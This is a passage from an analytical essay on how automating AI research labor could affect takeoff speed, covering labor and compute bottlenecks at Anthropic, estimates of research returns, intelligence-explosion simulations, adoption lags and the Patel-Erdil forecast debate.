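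| Speedup of overall progress | Speedup of algorithms | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 (AI's 80 percent share) | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.3 to 6.0 |
| 2 (Cotra's starting point) | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 3.7 to 4.6 | 14 to 21 |

In Cotra's model, 10 percent more labor would have sped up overall progress by only about 2 to 3 percent, the same as 10 percent more research compute. Labor held Anthropic back mainly because people could not supply the enormous increase needed to make a large difference. If AI can supply that increase, progress can speed up greatly even though the labor shortage was only moderate.

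### How much credit research compute deserves

METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but a company can also speed up research by running more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably did this and that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup.

The argument starts from Greenblatt's rule, which has exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute. If AI makes staff three times as productive, they can think of and write three times as many experiments, so each additional chip is more useful. Under the rule, the benefit of a little more research compute rises by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. If chips still cost the same, Anthropic should add research compute until it has also tripled, when the benefit of adding more falls back to its old level.

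Algorithms then improve three times as fast, since 3^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 3. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and splitting that share in the same proportions gives 44 percent for AI labor and 36 percent for research compute. METR's other factors still account for the remaining 20 percent.

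The weak assumption is that additional research compute costs the same per unit however much Anthropic adds. New chips are hard to get quickly, and any that the company takes from its customers or its large training runs would otherwise have earned revenue or produced better models. If each doubling of research compute doubled the cost of adding another unit, tripling the output of staff would justify only about 50 percent more research compute. Labor's share of the joint gain would then rise from 55 to about 78 percent, which is 62 percent of the whole acceleration.

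Tadepalli's argument is also about what Anthropic had reason to do, and the public figures don't show whether the company did it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure in 2023 at only $433 million, but the growth since then includes spending on training and serving customers as well as research. Research compute could also have grown very fast without causing an acceleration if it was already growing that fast before October 2025.

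How much credit AI deserves for the acceleration also depends on what "credit" means. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its staff more productive, METR could be right that most of the acceleration would not have happened without AI. Tadepalli could also be right that AI labor would have achieved much less with the old supply of chips.

The most important consequence for the labor bottleneck is that staff need a smaller uplift to double overall progress. If research compute grows in step with labor, they need an uplift of 2.5 to 3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's version squares that figure, which gives 6 to 9. Kwa's estimate of 2.8 from the code figures falls between 2.5 and 3, but it describes the second quarter, and AI has improved since.

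On Tadepalli's account, Anthropic lacked people to run more experiments, but it had no large stock of idle chips either, so it needed more chips once AI provided the labor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute among the things the public should be able to track. Figures for research compute before and after October 2025 would show how much Anthropic added.

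## What automating the labor would do to takeoff speed

Anthropic's research sped up while people were still doing much of the work. If AI took over the rest, a company could multiply its research labor within months, while new chips would still take years to arrive. The speedup would depend on what the added labor could do with the chips the company already had.

### Ten times the labor, then a hundred

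Suppose a company keeps its research compute fixed and increases its research labor tenfold or 100-fold. Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives labor an exponent of 0.55, so software progress would be 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labor and 12.6 times as fast with 100 times. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on labor and compute, it would be 1.8 times as fast with ten times the labor and just under twice as fast with 100 times. If labor and compute work only in fixed proportions, and the company already has the right balance, the extra labor would not speed up progress.

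Larger training runs also contribute to AI progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, and software accounted for two-thirds of past progress, as Greenblatt thinks, then

pace of overall progress = 1/3 + 2/3 × pace of software progress

where 1 is the old pace.

| How labor and research compute combine | Increase in labor | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
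| Exponent of 0.55 on labor | 10 times | 3.5 times as fast | 2.7 times as fast |
| Exponent of 0.55 on labor | 100 times | 12.6 | 8.7 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, equal weights | 10 times | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, equal weights | 100 times | just under 2 | 1.7 |
| Fixed proportions, already in balance | 10 or 100 times | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 12.6 is probably too high even if the exponent is right, because Greenblatt's rule is meant for smaller changes and for existing staff working faster. With Davidson's parallelization penalty (a λ of 0.7), 100 times as many agents would make software progress only 5.9 times as fast. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory with twice the inputs can make twice as much, but two research teams may make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth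 almost nothing.

The increase in labor could be much larger than 100-fold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could use its chips to do the daily work of 20 million researchers, though the number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would stop using those chips to serve customers.

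### A later start and a shorter takeoff

A labor shortage could make a compute-based forecast wrong in both directions. Suppose the forecast puts AI that can do engineering and data work four years away, and AI that can do all cognitive work four years later. The forecaster expected software to keep improving at its old pace, but the number of chips grows faster than the number of people who can use them well, and the shortage halves that pace. Overall progress then runs at two-thirds of the forecast pace, and the first milestone takes six years instead of four.

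At that point AI multiplies the company's research labor by 100. The table shows what happens next, assuming labor and compute would have been in balance without the shortage.

| | Software progress after automation (forecast pace = 1) | Time between the milestones | Second milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1 | 4 years | year 8 |
| Exponent of 0.55 on labor | 6.3 | 0.9 years | year 6.9 |
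| Elasticity of 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 years | year 8.5 |
| Fixed proportions | 1 | 4 years | year 10 |

With an exponent of 0.55, takeoff starts two years late, lasts less than 11 months and ends a year earlier than forecast. With an elasticity of 0.5, software progress becomes nearly four times as fast as it was during the shortage but less than twice as fast as forecast, so takeoff is shorter than forecast but still ends late. With fixed proportions, which fit Whitfill and Wu's estimate for experiments near the frontier scale, automation only ends the shortage, so everything happens two years late but at the forecast speed.

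The example exaggerates the contrast by making labor jump suddenly. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled suggests that AI is already relieving the shortage gradually. Gradual relief brings the first milestone forward and puts some of the acceleration before it. The example also holds the new pace constant, but if AI is doing the research, the pace will probably change as the AI improves.

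### When better software produces more researchers

If a software improvement halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next improvement is usually harder to find. Forecasters describe the balance between these effects with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

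Suppose software has just doubled in quality, so a company has twice as many AI researchers, and none of their work overlaps. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one, the larger workforce finishes it in 75 percent of the time, so progress accelerates and r is about 1.7. If the next doubling takes 2.5 times as much research, it takes 25 percent longer than the last, so progress slows down and r is about 0.76, below the value of 1 at which the pace stays constant.

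The equation that Chan and colleagues use is

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is research labor, c is a constant and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ is again the return to doing more research in parallel. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if r = λ/β is above 1.

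Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by combining evidence on research inputs with their own judgment. Tadepalli (2026) made another estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and compared it with earlier ones, including work on chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues and two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

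| Estimate by | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI, staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Past software progress, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
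| Forethought | Progress in several areas of AI | none given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it. The evidence therefore leans toward acceleration without ruling out a slowdown.

### Why r may be lower than it looks

These estimates come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding chips. Researchers had more compute for experiments each year, and some of their progress was due to that compute. An estimate that attributes all the progress to labor will be too high for a future in which labor grows and compute does not.

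The correction could be large. The averages that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill's work give an r of 1.39. If research compute had grown only as fast as labor, and labor's exponent were 0.55, the r for labor alone would be 0.55 × 1.39, or about 0.76. Research compute probably grew faster than labor, which would lower this r further. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 1.2 already includes a downward adjustment for compute, but it also includes an upward adjustment for AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous.

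Larger training runs also made inventions such as the Transformer more valuable, so part of the measured benefit of these inventions came from companies building bigger clusters. If training runs stopped growing, new inventions of this kind would help less.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why r could be higher than the estimates. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they treat a smarter AI as a larger number of ordinary ones, though even a huge number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill measured labor by counting authors on published papers, which could have made their estimates too high or too low.

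### How fast the acceleration could be

Chan and colleagues use the same averages to calculate how quickly progress would speed up if nothing else limited it. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

The calculation uses a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence from paid software projects, where λ was well below 1. With a λ of 0.7 and the same r, a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17. But the calculation also starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump from automation itself. If software progress were already 3.5 times as fast when the feedback began, the original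 estimate would fall from 17 months to about five.

An r below 1 would not cancel that first jump. Suppose software progress becomes 3.5 times as fast, but each doubling then takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, as it would if λ and r were both 0.7. The pace would fall back to its old level after about six doublings, but those six doublings would take 14 months instead of 27.

Davidson and Houlden simulated both effects together, holding compute fixed. The AI in their simulations could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally good copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This made software progress two to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of eight. The pace then rose or fell depending on r, which declined as software approached its ultimate limits. They placed those limits six to 16 orders of magnitude away.

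Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of overall AI progress, at the recent pace, happening in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten. They attributed half of the recent pace to software, so three years of overall progress without more compute would require six years of software progress at its usual rate. They had little confidence in the exact numbers, and their scenario includes no pauses for people to study the new systems or check that they are safe.

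Training time could also slow an explosion, because large runs can take three months or more. If training became ten times as efficient, a company could produce an equally capable model in about nine days, or instead spend three months on a better one. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which companies use some of the efficiency gains to shorten their training runs, and their broad conclusions held.

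### Cheaper AI and fewer human tasks

A model that represents research labor as a single number implies that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates how efficiently AI does the tasks it can do from how many tasks it can do.

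With a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, progress can keep accelerating only if the compute needed to run AI falls fast enough for the same chips to supply ever more labor. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't hold up everything else. Even extremely fast improvement in one can't make up for falling short on the other.

If AI only got cheaper, the human tasks would limit research, as in Amdahl's law. The limit in Tadepalli's model, with unlimited AI labor, is

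maximum research effort = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the human workforce, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity between research tasks (not between labor and research compute). Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. AI that could do half of the tasks would then raise research effort to at most 5.9 times what people could do alone. At 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. This steep rise is another reason to expect a late but sudden takeoff. People move to the remaining tasks as AI takes over the others, and the last few tasks limit how much a very large supply of AI labor can contribute.

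If AI only learned more tasks, the company would have to spread the same chips over more kinds of work. If those chips can run the equivalent of 50 researchers for each human researcher, total effort can rise to at most 51 times the human level, even if AI can do nearly everything.

Tadepalli compares two rates to see how close the world is to meeting each condition. The computing needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance had been halving about every 9.0 months, and research staff had been doubling about every 9.7 months. Dividing 9.7 by 9.0 gives a return of about 1.07, barely above the 1 needed for acceleration.

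For the second condition, Tadepalli used the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how much research work AI can do at a given time horizon. Each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60 percent of the work left to people, so if people were doing 40 percent, one doubling would leave them with 16 percent. After removing the growth in time horizons that came from more training compute, Tadepalli got a return of 3.45, well above 1.

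Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not get cheaper fast enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

The return of 1.07 is very sensitive to the inputs. Tadepalli assumed that staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, but another estimate for OpenAI is 1.6-fold, which would raise the return to nearly 2. One of Tadepalli's sources for efficiency would instead lower it to about 0.1, if we count only inventions that help at any scale, because efficiency then rose by only about 9 percent a year from 2012 to 2023. We therefore can't tell from the published data whether AI gets cheaper fast enough.

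The return of 3.45 has a different weakness, which is that it assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, however messy. METR found that models designed no useful evaluations even though they finished much longer tasks with clear answers. If the last tasks left to humans are hard because nobody can easily check the results, lengthening AI's time horizon will automate them more slowly than the model predicts. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it shows whether AI could supply enough labor for an explosion but not whether there would be enough chips to run the experiments.

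### One laboratory and thousands of firms

Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work because AI companies understand the research, own the records of it and can change their systems without asking a customer. Most of the research also takes place on computers.

Much of the work of integrating AI has to be repeated in every organization. A hospital and a bank may use the same model, but they have different software, records and legal duties. Each needs someone to connect the model to its systems and decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes. If 100,000 firms each needed ten person-years of such work, the total would be a million person-years. AI agents could do a lot of it, but they can't give themselves access to a hospital's records or approve their own use.

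In the earlier example with an exponent of 0.55, automation cut the time between the two milestones from four years to 0.9 years. Suppose a typical firm then needs three years to put the new AI to use. Automation makes takeoff inside the laboratory more than four times as fast, but it shortens the firm's total wait by less than half, from seven years to 3.9.

Adoption could be much slower. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by people and organizations. They give the example of medicine, where AI may discover drugs much faster but clinical trials still take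 years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster.

Davidson expects a much shorter delay, with AI learning most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion. The two views are partly about different dates, when a company builds AI that can do a job and when most employers use it. The second may come long after the first, so a forecast of takeoff speed is incomplete without stating which date it is for.

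Kapoor and colleagues also have doubts about takeoff inside the laboratory. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite an AI system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, but note that workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

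### Why Patel expects 2030 and Erdil expects 2040

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave forecasts about a decade apart, though for slightly different milestones. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by autumn 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This progress is a major reason Patel now expects superintelligence sooner than earlier in the year, when Patel would have said it was most of a decade away. Patel thinks AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company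 mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models, and it can often find out by running a test.

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Automated research would then compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, about six years' worth, into one year. Davidson and Houlden gave a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would be compressed into one, and a 20 percent chance that more than ten would. Patel's central expectation is therefore on the fast side of their forecast, but within it.

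In a reply on X, Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define the measure of success before AI can improve on it, and that much of this definition comes from data and RL environments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered with examples of general measures, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also cited a study, done with a Princeton student, of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and that most of the improvement came from better filtering and AI-written text. Machine learning researchers do the filtering and generate the text, so AI that could replace them could do this work too.

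That answer is good for pretraining but weaker for RL tasks in law or medicine, where people with other kinds of expertise have to work out what a good result looks like. General measures can show that a model has improved at learning, but a company still needs tasks that teach the model the particular job.

Erdil doubts that the feedback loop would last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil said this would require AI to keep finding better ways to use a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data until its software had improved by many factors of ten. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put it above 50 percent and expected AI's need for so much data to disappear quickly once research had accelerated.

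Their disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens after AI takes over the research, when r and the supply of compute matter most. Patel cites the acceleration at Anthropic as evidence for a short timeline, and it does show that AI can supply useful research labor. But more labor would speed up progress for a while even if r were below 1. To get evidence about r, researchers would have to check whether each further improvement in software takes less time than the last, after allowing for new chips and work that AI has newly taken over from people.
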